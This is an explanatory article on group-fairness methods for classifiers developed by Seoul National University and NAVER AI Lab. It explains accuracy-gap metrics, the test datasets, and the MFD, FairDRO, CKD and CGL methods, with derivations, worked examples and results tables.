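# Group Fairness Research by NAVER AI Lab and Seoul National University

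## What group fairness means and who did this work

Between 2021 and 2024, Taesup Moon's group at Seoul National University developed ways to train classifiers whose accuracy differs less between demographic groups. Sanghyuk Chun of NAVER AI Lab, part of the South Korean internet company NAVER, joined the work from the second paper on. The 2021 method requires a group label for every training example. In guessing age from photographs, it cut the largest accuracy gap between ethnic groups from 39.25 to 28.50 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. The 2022 method works when only some examples have group labels. With one photograph in ten labelled by ethnicity, it raised accuracy by 8.23 points and narrowed the gap by 8.75 points, compared with training on the labelled photographs alone.

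A classifier is a model that learns from examples with known answers to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. The known answer for an example is its target label, such as the age band of the person in a photograph. The example's group label is the person's demographic group, such as their ethnicity or sex, or a combination like "lighter-skinned male". The training procedure uses group labels to compare how the model treats different groups. The trained classifier does not receive the group label and predicts only the target label.

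Such comparisons matter because training for accuracy alone lowers the average error over all training examples, and a small group has little effect on that average. If 5% of the examples come from one group, and the model is right on 60% of those and 95% of the rest, its overall accuracy is still 93.25%. Getting every example in the small group right would raise that by only two points.

Small numbers are only part of the problem. If group and class tend to go together in the training data, the model can use signs of the group as a shortcut to the answer. Chun writes on a personal web page that "just training models as usual will lead to biased models" for this reason. The clearest demonstration, in *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021), uses pictures of objects instead of people. Its dataset, CIFAR-10S, is an altered version of a standard collection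 of small pictures in ten classes, with colour and greyscale standing in for two demographic groups. In five of the classes, 4,000 of the 5,000 training pictures are grey and 1,000 are in colour; in the other five the proportions are reversed. Half of all the pictures are therefore grey, and neither group is a minority overall. Each test picture appears once in colour and once in grey, so both groups contain the same objects. Plain training still produced a classifier with 79.62% accuracy and, in its worst class, a gap of 31.32 points between the colour and grey versions. A model trained on both versions of every picture did not have this problem.

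The two causes are harder to separate in photographs of people, but the gaps are real. In a 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial gender classifiers made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. This study is the usual reference, and the Seoul papers also cite it.

### The fairness condition and two ways to measure it

Group fairness is the requirement that a model treat demographic groups alike by some statistical measure. The measure in this research is accuracy within each class: for each class, the chance of a correct prediction should be the same in every group. Write $Y$ for the true class, $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class and $A$ for the group. The condition is then

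$$P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a', Y=y)$$

for every class $y$ and every pair of groups $a$ and $a'$. The left side is the share of people in group $a$ who truly belong to class $y$ and whom the classifier puts there.

Hardly any trained model meets this exactly, so the papers measure how far it misses. For a single class, take the largest difference between any two groups:

$$\Delta_y = \max_{a,a'} \left| P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a', Y=y) \right|$$

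The worst-class gap, ΔM, is the largest of these differences over all the classes. The average-class gap, ΔA, is their mean:

$$\Delta_M = \max_{y} \Delta_y, \qquad \Delta_A = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \sum_{y} \Delta_y$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes. Lower is fairer in both cases. Here is an invented classifier with two age classes and three groups; the cells give its accuracy.

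| True class | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 90% | 84% | 70% | 20 points |
| 40 and over | 80% | 86% | 88% | 8 points |

So ΔM is 20 points and ΔA is (20 + 8) / 2 = 14 points. If every cell holds the same number of people, the groups' overall accuracies are 85%, 85% and 79%, a gap of only 6 points. This gap is smaller because group 3 does worst in the first class and best in the second, and the differences partly cancel, which is why both measures compare groups within each class. Jung and colleagues reported both from the start because ΔM can expose one badly treated class that an average would dilute, while ΔA also includes the other classes.

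Neither number measures how good the classifier is. A model that answers "under 40" for everybody is right on the whole first row and wrong on the whole second row in all three groups, so it scores a perfect zero on both measures. A method could also close the gap in the first row by lowering groups 1 and 2 to 70%, which would make nobody better off. A gap therefore means little without the accuracy beside it. Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, which appeared at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2022, addressed this by setting a minimum accuracy. Among the settings they tried for each method, they reported the one with the lowest ΔM that kept at least 95% of the accuracy of plain training, or 90% on one of the smaller datasets. If no setting reached the minimum, they reported the most accurate one.

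Readers who go to the papers will meet the same condition under three names. The 2021 paper calls it equalized odds and the 2022 paper calls it equal opportunity, both terms from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro. Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, which introduced a method called FairDRO, settled on equalized conditional accuracy. That is the most accurate of the three, because full equalized odds asks for more. It requires the whole pattern of predictions to match across groups, wrong answers included:

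$$P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=a, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=a', Y=y)$$

for every true class $y$ and every predicted class $y'$. With two classes this adds nothing, as Jung and colleagues point out: there is only one way to be wrong, so equal accuracy implies equal errors. With three classes the two conditions come apart. Imagine that a classifier correctly places 70% of people aged 20 to 40 in both of two groups, but takes the remaining 30% for teenagers in one group and for over-40s in the other. The accuracies are equal and the condition holds, yet equalized odds fails by 30 points. If the classifier controls the sale of alcohol, only the first group gets turned away. A low ΔM on the three-band age task thus leaves open where the errors fall, and the 2023 paper reports the stricter measure for that task as well. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy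 Group Fairness?*, also use the full equalized-odds formula, though on two-class tasks, where their number equals ΔM.

Equal accuracy within classes is one of several fairness criteria. Another well-known criterion, demographic parity, requires predictions to be independent of the group. A model that predicts high incomes would have to predict them equally often for men and women, regardless of the incomes in the records. Equal accuracy within classes instead treats the target labels as correct and only requires the model to reproduce them equally well for every group, which is a weakness wherever the labels themselves are prejudiced. In the 2021 paper, Jung and colleagues call the choice of criterion an open question that can depend on the social and cultural background and on the application. They chose equal accuracy within classes largely because it extends easily to many classes and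 many groups.

### The test data

Five datasets carry most of the evidence.

| Dataset | Contents | Target label | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | More than 20,000 face photographs | Age: 0–19, 20–40, over 40 | White, Black, Asian, Indian |
| CelebA | About 200,000 face photographs | "Attractive" or "blond hair" | Female, male |
| COMPAS | About 5,000 records of defendants | Reoffended or not | Caucasian, non-Caucasian |
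| Adult | About 45,000 records of individuals | Income above $50,000 a year or not | Female, male |
| CIFAR-10S | 50,000 training pictures of objects | Ten object classes | Colour, greyscale |

UTKFace, with three classes and four groups, is the hardest of the four datasets about people, and the methods differ most on it. The researchers left out its fifth ethnic category, "Others", which includes Hispanic and Latino people. An algorithm called DEX and human annotators labelled the faces, so the "true" group label is itself a judgement about a photograph. COMPAS comes from public records of the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica used in a 2016 investigation of software that predicts reoffending. COMPAS and Adult are tables of facts about people rather than images, and they serve mainly to check that a method works outside computer vision. The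 last two studies each add a dataset, one of online comments and one of more face photographs.

The UTKFace and CelebA test sets have the same number of examples for every combination of class and group, so the accuracy figures weight each group equally, unlike figures from a real population. Methods can be compared only within a paper, because baseline accuracy differs between papers. Plain training on UTKFace reached 74.54% accuracy in the 2021 paper and 80.29% in the 2022 paper, though the worst-class gap was nearly the same (39.25 and 39.00 points).

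The researchers themselves warned about CelebA, a dataset that marks each face with 40 yes-or-no attributes, one of which is "attractive". The 2021 paper followed earlier fairness work in using "attractive" as its only CelebA target. In the 2022 paper, Jung and colleagues moved "attractive" to the supplement, put "blond hair" in the main text, and called the older target "subjective and potentially unethical". They noted that it correlates strongly with the "male" attribute, which most of the other attributes do not. They said they used CelebA because it is ten times the size of UTKFace. They asked readers to treat the "attractive" results as auxiliary and cautioned that classifiers for attractiveness can raise ethical concerns. The warning seems right even for a model that meets the fairness condition, since a model with a gap of zero on this task would still reproduce the annotators' opinions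 of people's looks, with equal accuracy for women and men.

The term for the group label also changed, from "gender" in the earlier papers to "sex" in Jung and colleagues' study of counterfactual fairness. They chose "sex" because "gender" suggests a social identity, while their images vary physical traits such as facial hair and jawline. They add that a binary label cannot fully represent even those traits.

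### Who did what

The 2021 paper has no NAVER author, and its acknowledgements do not mention NAVER. Its first three authors, Sangwon Jung, Donggyu Lee and Taeeon Park, contributed equally and were all at Sungkyunkwan University in Suwon. The fourth, Moon, gave Seoul National University as an affiliation. The affiliations differ because Moon taught at Sungkyunkwan from 2017 until February 2021 and moved to Seoul National University that March. Two Korean public programmes funded the work: the National Research Foundation's mid-career grants and a government project on detecting and mitigating bias in AI.

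NAVER's involvement began with the 2022 paper. Jung did that work during an internship at NAVER AI Lab, and Chun and Moon are the corresponding authors. The acknowledgements of this paper and the two later studies name the SNU-NAVER Hyperscale AI Center. Jung, Chun and Moon (2022) released the code that April under NAVER Corp.'s copyright, with a licence that lets anyone use and modify it for free.

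Both later studies list authors from Seoul National University and Chun at NAVER. Jung and Park share first authorship of the 2023 FairDRO paper. The computer-science bibliography dblp, on its *Sangwon Jung* page, records a 2025 journal version in *Neural Networks* with Park listed first. Jung and Sumin Yu share first authorship of the counterfactual study, which dates from 2024, although the preprint only went online in July 2026. Only Jung and Moon are on all four papers.

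The preprint's late date makes its affiliations misleading, since the team has dispersed. Moon is still a professor at Seoul National University, but Jung is now a postdoctoral researcher at KAIST and Korea University. Chun's personal page still lists NAVER AI Lab as employer. However, *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, February 2026), a paper on language models that Chun co-wrote, lists Chun's affiliation as Princeton University. The paper is probably more reliable because it is dated.

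## Fair feature distillation and the two later methods that need every group label

Jung and colleagues designed their 2021 method, MMD-based Fair Distillation (MFD), for an organisation that finds its deployed classifier is unfair. The usual remedy is to train a replacement from scratch with an added fairness term, but this discards everything the old model learned and can reduce accuracy. Some of that knowledge probably works equally well for every group. In their example, a model that rates attractiveness relies heavily on skin colour but has also learned something about face shape. MFD is meant to pass the knowledge of face shape to the replacement without the reliance on skin colour.

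### How MFD works

Distillation trains a new model, the student, with the help of an existing one, the teacher. In the standard version, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced in 2015, the student learns from the true labels and from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each class. The student is often smaller and needs less computation. In MFD, the teacher and student have the same architecture, and the aim is a fairer model.

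In standard distillation, a student can inherit or amplify its teacher's biases, according to *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits* (2025). When Jung and colleagues tried standard distillation on UTKFace, accuracy rose from 74.54% to 76.17%, but the worst-class gap (ΔM) grew from 39.25 to 41.25 points. That increase is within the variation between runs, though the gap also grew on the other two datasets. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that even a debiased teacher can produce a student more biased than itself, and that a more capable teacher does not guarantee a less biased student.

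MFD works on features instead of probabilities. A photograph's features are the numbers the network computes in its second-to-last layer, just before it scores the classes. For each class, such as the over-40s, MFD pools the teacher's features across all groups and trains the student to bring each group's features closer to that pool. This requires a group label for every photograph.

The distance between two collections of features is their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Formally, this is the largest difference between the two collections' averages that any function from a certain family can produce. In practice, the squared MMD comes from comparing pairs:

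$$D^2(p,q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,z)], \qquad k(x,z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-z\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ come from the first collection, $z$ and $z'$ come from the second, and $\sigma$ sets the scale. The similarity function $k$ is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the collections match, pairs across them are as similar as pairs within them, so the terms cancel. With this $k$, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it also detects differences that comparing averages would miss, such as a wider spread.

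The student then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{y} \sum_{a} D^2\left(p^T_y,\; p^S_{a,y}\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters and $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is cross-entropy, the ordinary loss that rewards a high probability for the correct class. $p^T_y$ is the teacher's group-averaged feature distribution for class $y$, and $p^S_{a,y}$ is the student's distribution for group $a$ in that class. A larger λ puts more weight on the matching. UTKFace, with three classes and four groups, gives twelve distances to shrink.

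Training estimates these distances from batches of 128 examples, and a random batch would contain too few examples of the rarest combinations of class and group. The smallest combination in UTKFace has 336 of some 22,000 photographs, or about two per batch. Jung and colleagues therefore sample with replacement so that every combination makes up an equal share of each batch, which is ten or eleven photographs for UTKFace. This resampling is itself an established fairness method, so they also tested it alone.

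### What the two lemmas prove

Lemma 1 concerns distillation. It weights each squared distance by the share of examples in that class and group, and shows that the total is at least the squared distance between the teacher's and the student's overall feature distributions. If the shares are equal, as in the balanced batches, shrinking MFD's penalty therefore also makes the student resemble the teacher. The proof uses two facts: the average of squares is at least the square of the average, and choosing the best function separately for each part gives a total at least as large as choosing one function for the whole.

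Lemma 2 concerns fairness. For every class $y$,

$$\sum_{a} D^2(p^T_y, p^S_{a,y}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a,a'} D^2(p^S_{a,y}, p^S_{a',y})$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of groups. The right side measures how far the student's groups are from one another, so the penalty puts a ceiling on the differences between groups.

Suppose we replace the distributions with single numbers, so that the teacher's average feature is 3 and the student's group means are 2.5 and 3.8. The left side is 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.89. The groups are 1.3 apart and the sum counts the pair in both orders, so the right side is 2 × 1.3² / 4 = 0.845. The difference of 0.045 equals 2 × 0.15², where 0.15 is the distance between the student's overall mean, 3.15, and the teacher's. In general, the penalty splits exactly into the spread between the student's groups and the distance of their common centre from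 the teacher.

If the penalty reached zero, every group in a class would have the same distribution of features. The last layer receives only the features, so the predictions would have the same distribution too, and even full equalized odds would hold. In practice, the penalty stays well above zero during training, and a match on the training data may not carry over to new photographs.

### The 2021 results

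Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then ΔM in points. The teacher is the model trained in the standard way. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict the group from the classifier's output and penalises the classifier when the prediction is correct. The two partial versions of MFD each keep only one of its effects.

| Method | CIFAR-10S | UTKFace | CelebA ("attractive") |
|---|---|---|---|
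| Teacher | 79.62 / 31.32 | 74.54 / 39.25 | 78.33 / 21.81 |
| Resampling alone | 82.69 / 7.13 | 75.23 / 38.50 | 79.67 / 5.22 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 62.49 / 23.07 | 74.67 / 36.00 | 76.10 / 3.34 |
| MFD, distillation only | 80.13 / 29.83 | 75.42 / 38.50 | 78.43 / 20.59 |
| MFD, fairness only (no teacher) | 82.45 / 6.18 | 72.42 / 35.00 | 79.84 / 2.98 |
| Full MFD | 82.77 / 6.08 | 74.69 / 28.50 | 80.15 / 5.86 |

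MFD narrowed the gap on all three datasets, and accuracy was slightly higher each time. The 0.15-point rise on UTKFace is too small to be meaningful, since accuracy there varied by about a point between runs, but the gap narrowed by much more than it varied between runs. Jung, Lee and colleagues report these variations, measured over four runs, in *Supplementary Materials for Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition*. They also mention that the training schedule depended on the test-set loss, so all the figures may be a little optimistic.

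Most of the evidence for MFD comes from UTKFace. On CIFAR-10S, resampling alone did nearly as well. On CelebA, both resampling and adversarial debiasing had smaller gaps than MFD, although the differences are within the variation between runs. Adversarial debiasing combined with standard distillation beat MFD on both accuracy (80.31%) and gap (4.05) there. MFD was the only method that improved both accuracy and fairness on every dataset, as Jung and colleagues say, but resampling plus standard distillation came close, improving accuracy and ΔM on all three. On UTKFace, though, its average-class gap only equalled the teacher's, and its ΔM of 37.50 was nine points worse than MFD's.

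### Where the fairness comes from

Jung and colleagues chose the group-averaged target because they expected that "the group-specific features would wash out" and the features useful for every group would remain. This explanation is doubtful because MFD averages distributions, not the features themselves. If the teacher places grey pictures of cats around 0 and colour pictures around 6, the averaged distribution has half its mass around 0 and half around 6, with none around 3. The group-specific features are still in the target, but every group now has the same target. This is enough because the part of the penalty that measures the spread between groups does not involve the teacher.

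Jung and colleagues trained teachers on increasingly skewed versions of CIFAR-10S while keeping the student's training data the same. The teachers became less accurate and less fair, but the student's fairness gap hardly changed. Jung and colleagues took this as a sign that MFD extracts the unbiased features even from a bad teacher. The result is also consistent with the teacher having little effect on the student's fairness.

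They had tested the idea of averaging more directly, using an unbiased teacher trained on every CIFAR-10S picture in both colour and grey. The students trained on the skewed data and copied the teacher's features for each picture. The gap stayed large when the teacher received the same version as the student. It fell sharply, even without averaging, when the teacher always received the grey version or always the colour one. Averaging the teacher's features for the two versions gave the smallest gap, so averaging does seem to help. But the test relied on matched pairs, which are not available for ordinary photographs of people.

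The version without a teacher is the best evidence of what the teacher contributes. It did about as well as full MFD on CIFAR-10S and had a smaller gap on CelebA, but on UTKFace its accuracy was two points lower and its gap 6.5 points wider. A teacher therefore seems to help with both fairness and accuracy when there are many groups and classes, perhaps because it gives the groups' features a stable target to match. The comparison is imperfect because the version without a teacher also used a simplified form of the penalty.

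### Later tests by other researchers

Other researchers confirmed that MFD narrows gaps but found a larger loss of accuracy. In *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022), MFD cut the average gap between men and women on CelebA's "attractive" label from 27.8 to 7.4 points, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.0%. For "big nose", the gap fell from 17.6 to 7.3 points and accuracy dropped by six points. The paper's own method, FSCL+, had smaller gaps and higher accuracy than MFD on both tasks. *Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space* (2024) later applied MMD to the classifier's raw class scores and reported gaps on CelebA that were on average 40.6% smaller than those of FSCL+.

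*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 methods under the same conditions and found that none performed best in every test. It also reported the least favourable result for MFD. On CelebA's "blond hair" label, MFD left a gap of 39.9 points, compared with 4.8 for undersampling, which discards examples until every combination of class and group is the same size. On CIFAR-10S the gaps were 17.4 and 1.5, by a measure close to the average-class gap, for which Jung and colleagues had reported 2.73 with a smaller network. MFD also took longer to train on CelebA, at about 7.3 hours compared with 3.8 for undersampling.

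Tuning may explain part of the discrepancy. Yang and colleagues started from each method's published settings, and the λ values from 2021 were only 3 and 7. In their later study of counterfactual fairness, Jung and colleagues searched λ values up to a million and reduced MFD's "blond hair" gap to 19.00. A method that needs such a search is harder to rely on than one that only discards data.

### FairDRO

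MFD narrows the accuracy gap indirectly, by making features alike, and it needs a neural network and a trained teacher. FairDRO, short for fairness-aware distributionally robust optimization, needs neither. Jung and colleagues presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023. It changes how much each group's mistakes count. Within each class, group $a$ gets the weight

$$q_a = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} + \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}} \cdot \frac{L_a - \bar{L}}{\sqrt{\sum_{b} (L_b - \bar{L})^2}}$$

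where $L_a$ is the group's loss (here its error rate), $\bar{L}$ is the average over the groups, and ρ controls the strength.

If two groups have losses of 0.30 and 0.10, their weights at ρ = 0.5 are 0.854 and 0.146, so training concentrates on the group that does worse. At ρ = 2 the weights are 1.207 and −0.207, and the negative weight rewards the model for making more errors on the group that does better.

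The formula gives the weights that make the total loss as large as possible within a limit set by ρ, and "distributionally robust" refers to training against this worst case. At ρ = 0.5 the weighted loss is 0.271, which exceeds the plain average of 0.20 by 0.071, or $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the two losses. Jung and colleagues prove that this standard deviation and the accuracy gap for a class bound each other up to a constant factor, so the reweighting penalises the average-class gap (ΔA) itself, at least in theory. In practice, the error rates set the weights, but training uses cross-entropy to update the model because error rates do not change smoothly enough to train on.

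With two groups, the weights depend only on which group does worse, so losses of 0.21 and 0.19 give the same weights as a much larger gap would. The weights can therefore swing back and forth as the worse-off group changes. To steady them, the researchers blend each new set of weights with the old one, with the new set counting for less as training goes on.

Negative weights can narrow a gap between groups partly by lowering accuracy, including for the people whom the classifier already serves worst. On Adult, the income dataset, allowing negative weights cut ΔA from 5.76 to 1.99 points, but accuracy in the worst-off combination of class and group also fell, from 77.38% to 75.60%, below the 76.86% of plain training. On CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not, accuracy in the worst-off combination fell by more than four points, though it stayed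 above plain training.

The same paper compares FairDRO with MFD. On UTKFace, plain training had an average gap of 19.42 points. MFD reduced it to 16.08 and FairDRO to 14.25, but MFD was more accurate than FairDRO (81.83% against 79.48%). On CivilComments, where the groups are the ethnicities that the comments mention, MFD reduced the gap only from 12.24 points with plain training to 11.36, while FairDRO reduced it to 7.07. Jung and colleagues concluded that MFD's performance depends on the type of task.

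### Counterfactual fairness and CKD

The last study covers individuals as well as groups. A classifier is counterfactually fair if changing only a person's sensitive attribute, such as sex, would not change its prediction for that person. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) had shown that under certain causal conditions a counterfactually fair model also meets group-fairness criteria. Jung and colleagues tested whether this holds for photographs and presented the work in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2024.

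The test needs pictures of the same person as the other sex. Jung and colleagues made them with InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions such as "turn the woman into a man". They edited 720 photographs from CelebA and 632 from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), both collections of face images. Five people then checked whether each edit had changed only the sex-related features. The 230 CelebA images and 144 LFW images that passed form the test sets CelebA-CF and LFW-CF. For CelebA, the checkers rejected 80% of the edits of men but 57% of the edits of women, so most of the remaining originals are women.

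On CelebA-CF, a plainly trained model changed its "blond hair" prediction for 10.26% of the images when the person's sex was edited. Counterfactual pairing, which penalises a model for treating an image and its edited version differently, reduced this to 2.53%, or about six images. But it clearly did not improve the gap between men and women on the ordinary CelebA test set, which went from 47.10 to 51.01 points, an increase within the variation between runs.

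Hair length may explain this. It correlates with sex in the photographs, but beards and jawlines do not cause it, so the editor is supposed to leave it unchanged. A model that has learned to ignore jawlines can still rely on hair length. Its prediction will be the same for the original and the edited picture, which have the same hair, but it will still treat women and men differently overall. Jung and colleagues prove that the group gap of a counterfactually fair classifier cannot exceed the largest effect that such an attribute can have on its predictions. When they altered the hair length in 160 photographs, predictions flipped for 15.27% of them with plain training and for 20.37% with counterfactual pairing.

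Their remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CKD), uses matched pairs like those in the 2021 colour-and-grey test, but with edited faces. The teacher computes features for a photograph and its edited version, and the student learns to produce the average of those features for both images. CKD also includes the pairing penalty. Because the edit instruction depends on the person's recorded sex, the method needs that label for every training image.

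| CelebA, "blond hair" | Accuracy | Flipped predictions | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 |
| MFD | 94.37% | 4.61% | 19.00 |
| MFD with edited images added | 93.78% | 3.87% | 14.36 |
| CKD | 93.08% | 4.44% | 13.23 |

CKD had the smallest gap, and its predictions flipped for only 10.85% of the photographs with altered hair. Its lead over MFD is less certain than it looks from the averages, because MFD's gap varied by 6.44 points between runs. Adding the edited images to MFD's training data also removed most of the difference. On LFW the two methods' gaps were almost equal (1.88 and 2.15), but CKD halved the share of flipped predictions, from 16.07% to 7.94%.

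CKD's results also depend on how its teacher was trained, unlike MFD's in the 2021 test. The CelebA gap was 13.23 points with a plainly trained teacher, but 34.49 with a teacher trained by counterfactual pairing, which relied more on hair length. This is probably because CKD sets a separate target for each photograph. Averaging a face with its edited version removes much of the difference in jawline, but both versions have the same hair, so the student still learns the teacher's reliance on hair length.

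## Training fairly when only some examples have group labels

MFD, FairDRO and CKD all need a group label for every training example. Tables of personal records often have a column for sex or ethnicity, but photographs rarely come with that information, so someone has to label each one. People may also decline to disclose their group, and privacy law can restrict storing it. In the 2022 paper, Jung and colleagues therefore studied training data in which every example has a target label but only some have a group label, a problem they called Fair-PG (group fairness with partially annotated group labels).

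The simplest approach is to discard the examples without a group label and run a fair-training method on the rest. Jung and colleagues tried this with MFD and two methods by other researchers. FairHSIC, based on *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain* (2018), penalises statistical dependence between a network's features and the group labels. Label Bias Correction (LBC), which Jiang and Nachum (2019) introduced in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, repeatedly reweights the training examples to counteract bias in the data. Jung and colleagues simplified FairHSIC by keeping only one term of its loss, and LBC by updating the weights every five passes through the data instead of after each complete training run.

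At a group-label ratio of 10%, about 2,080 of the 20,813 UTKFace training photographs keep their group label. Plain training, which ignores fairness, had a worst-class gap (ΔM) of 39.00 points when it used all the photographs. Using only the labelled photographs, FairHSIC (42.00) and LBC (42.50) were less fair than plain training, while MFD (36.00) was slightly fairer. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The drop in accuracy, from 80.29% with plain training to between 70.38% and 73.88% with the three methods, is not small by that standard.

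Discarding a photograph discards its age label too, which explains the loss of accuracy. It also makes fairness harder to learn. A tenth of UTKFace's smallest combination of class and group is only about 34 photographs, and a network can treat the people in them fairly without treating new people fairly.

### How CGL fills in the labels

Another response is to train a second classifier to guess the group and then treat its guesses as true labels. This is called pseudo-labelling. With 10% of the labels, the group classifier for UTKFace was right 77.73% of the time, so more than a fifth of the guesses were wrong. Confidence-based Group Label assignment (CGL) keeps only the more confident guesses:

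1. Split the group-labelled examples at random into 80% for training and 20% for validation.
2. Train a group classifier on the 80%. It gives each group a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence.
3. Use the validation examples to choose a confidence threshold, τ.
4. For each example without a group label, keep the guess if the confidence is above τ. Otherwise draw a label at random, using the group shares in that example's class, P(group | class).
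5. Run any fair-training method on all the examples.

The algorithm picks the threshold that best separates right guesses from wrong ones. It scores each candidate by adding the number of right guesses above it to the number of wrong guesses at or below it. Suppose six validation photographs have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65, 0.6 and 0.5, and the classifier is right about the first, second and fifth. A threshold of 0.7 scores five out of six, because two right guesses are above it and all three wrong ones are at or below it. Every other candidate scores lower. On UTKFace, the chosen threshold separated right from wrong guesses with 85.43% accuracy.

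The random draw uses the example's class because groups can be unevenly spread across classes. If 60% of the labelled over-40s are White, an over-40 whose group is uncertain has a 60% chance of being labelled "White".

At τ = 0 the algorithm keeps every guess, which is ordinary pseudo-labelling, and at τ = 1 it assigns every missing label at random. The caption of the plot comparing thresholds on UTKFace reverses these extremes, as does the text discussing the plot. The caption equates thresholds below 0.25 with random labels, but with four groups the most likely group always has a probability of at least 0.25, so the algorithm would keep every guess. The reversal doesn't affect the main finding that an intermediate threshold gave a smaller gap than either extreme and that the algorithm's choice was close to the best one. Each point in the plot is an average of only two runs.

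### Why a random label can beat a guess

Jung and colleagues offer two propositions in support of the random labels. The first concerns how much a single example contributes to the measured gap between two groups. For an example $x$ in class $y$, the contribution is

$$\Delta(x,y) = P(x \mid A=1, y) - P(x \mid A=0, y) = P(x \mid y)\left(\frac{p}{\pi} - \frac{1-p}{1-\pi}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the example belongs to group 1 and $\pi$ is group 1's share of the class. The second form follows from Bayes' rule. If the groups are equally large, the bracket simplifies to $4p - 2$. A pseudo-label replaces $p$ with 1 or 0, while a random label replaces it with $\pi$, which makes the contribution zero.

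| Probability of group 1 | True contribution | With a pseudo-label | With a random label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 2 | 0 |

At a probability of 0.6, the random label's contribution is off by 0.4 times $P(x \mid y)$ and the pseudo-label's by 1.6 times. At 0.9, the random label's is off by 1.6 times and the pseudo-label's by 0.4 times. The errors are equal at 0.75, so the random label is better below that point.

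For a group that makes up a fraction $\pi$ of a class, the break-even point is $(1+\pi)/2$, so it is higher for larger groups. Jung and colleagues use this threshold in their proof. If group 1 makes up 80% of a class, a guess of group 1 needs a probability of 0.9 to be worth keeping, and a guess of group 0 needs only 0.6. CGL, however, applies one threshold to every group and class.

The algorithm's search also favours keeping any guess that is more likely right than wrong, so it tends to set τ where the classifier's actual accuracy drops to about 50%. For equal groups, the proposition's cutoff is 75%. With two groups and a classifier whose confidence matched its accuracy, even the weakest guess would be right half the time, so the search would keep them all. On two-group data, CGL's difference from ordinary pseudo-labelling therefore depends largely on the classifier being overconfident.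 It probably is, since more than 65% of its guesses on UTKFace had a confidence above 0.9. Jung and colleagues attribute this to training without any technique for correcting confidence.

The proof has other limits. It assumes an ideal group classifier that knows the true group probabilities for each class, whereas CGL trains a single classifier that ignores the class. It also holds the group shares fixed, although pseudo-labels can change them. If every example in a class had a 0.6 probability of belonging to group 1, pseudo-labelling would put them all in group 1 and leave group 0 empty. As Jung and colleagues acknowledge, being closer on each example also does not guarantee being closer on the total gap, because errors on different examples can cancel.

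The second proposition states that examples with random group labels add nothing, on average, to the measured fairness gap, because those labels carry no information about the group beyond what the class already gives. Suppose a tenth of the examples have true group labels, with an accuracy gap of 30 points between the groups, and the rest have random ones. The gap measured over all the examples is then 0.1 × 30 = 3 points. The advantage of keeping the other nine-tenths is that the classifier still learns from their target labels.

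Fair-training methods do not use this exact measure, so random labels can still affect them. Jung and colleagues expect random labels to act as regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits the training data. Random labels could also weaken the fairness term. MFD's penalty depends on squared distances, so if nine-tenths of the labels are random, the part that measures differences between groups falls to a hundredth of its size. A larger λ can offset this reduction, but any signal from the few true labels is then harder to distinguish from chance differences within a batch.

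### Results on UTKFace

CGL's best result came with MFD on UTKFace. These are the averages and standard deviations over four runs at a group-label ratio of 10%, with MFD on the full set of labels for comparison:

| Treatment of missing labels | Accuracy | ΔM | ΔA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the examples | 73.88 ± 0.78 | 36.00 ± 2.92 | 21.25 ± 2.66 |
| Random labels | 82.04 ± 0.34 | 37.25 ± 3.19 | 23.50 ± 1.80 |
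| Pseudo-labels | 79.17 ± 0.54 | 35.75 ± 4.49 | 20.00 ± 2.16 |
| CGL | 82.15 ± 0.58 | 27.25 ± 2.77 | 17.25 ± 1.04 |
| None missing | 81.15 ± 0.28 | 24.00 ± 1.58 | 15.67 ± 0.71 |

With 10% of the group labels, CGL came within about three points of MFD's gap with all of them. At that ratio, the other treatments barely improved on plain training's gap of 39.00. With half the labels, CGL's gap was 24.25, practically the same as with the full set.

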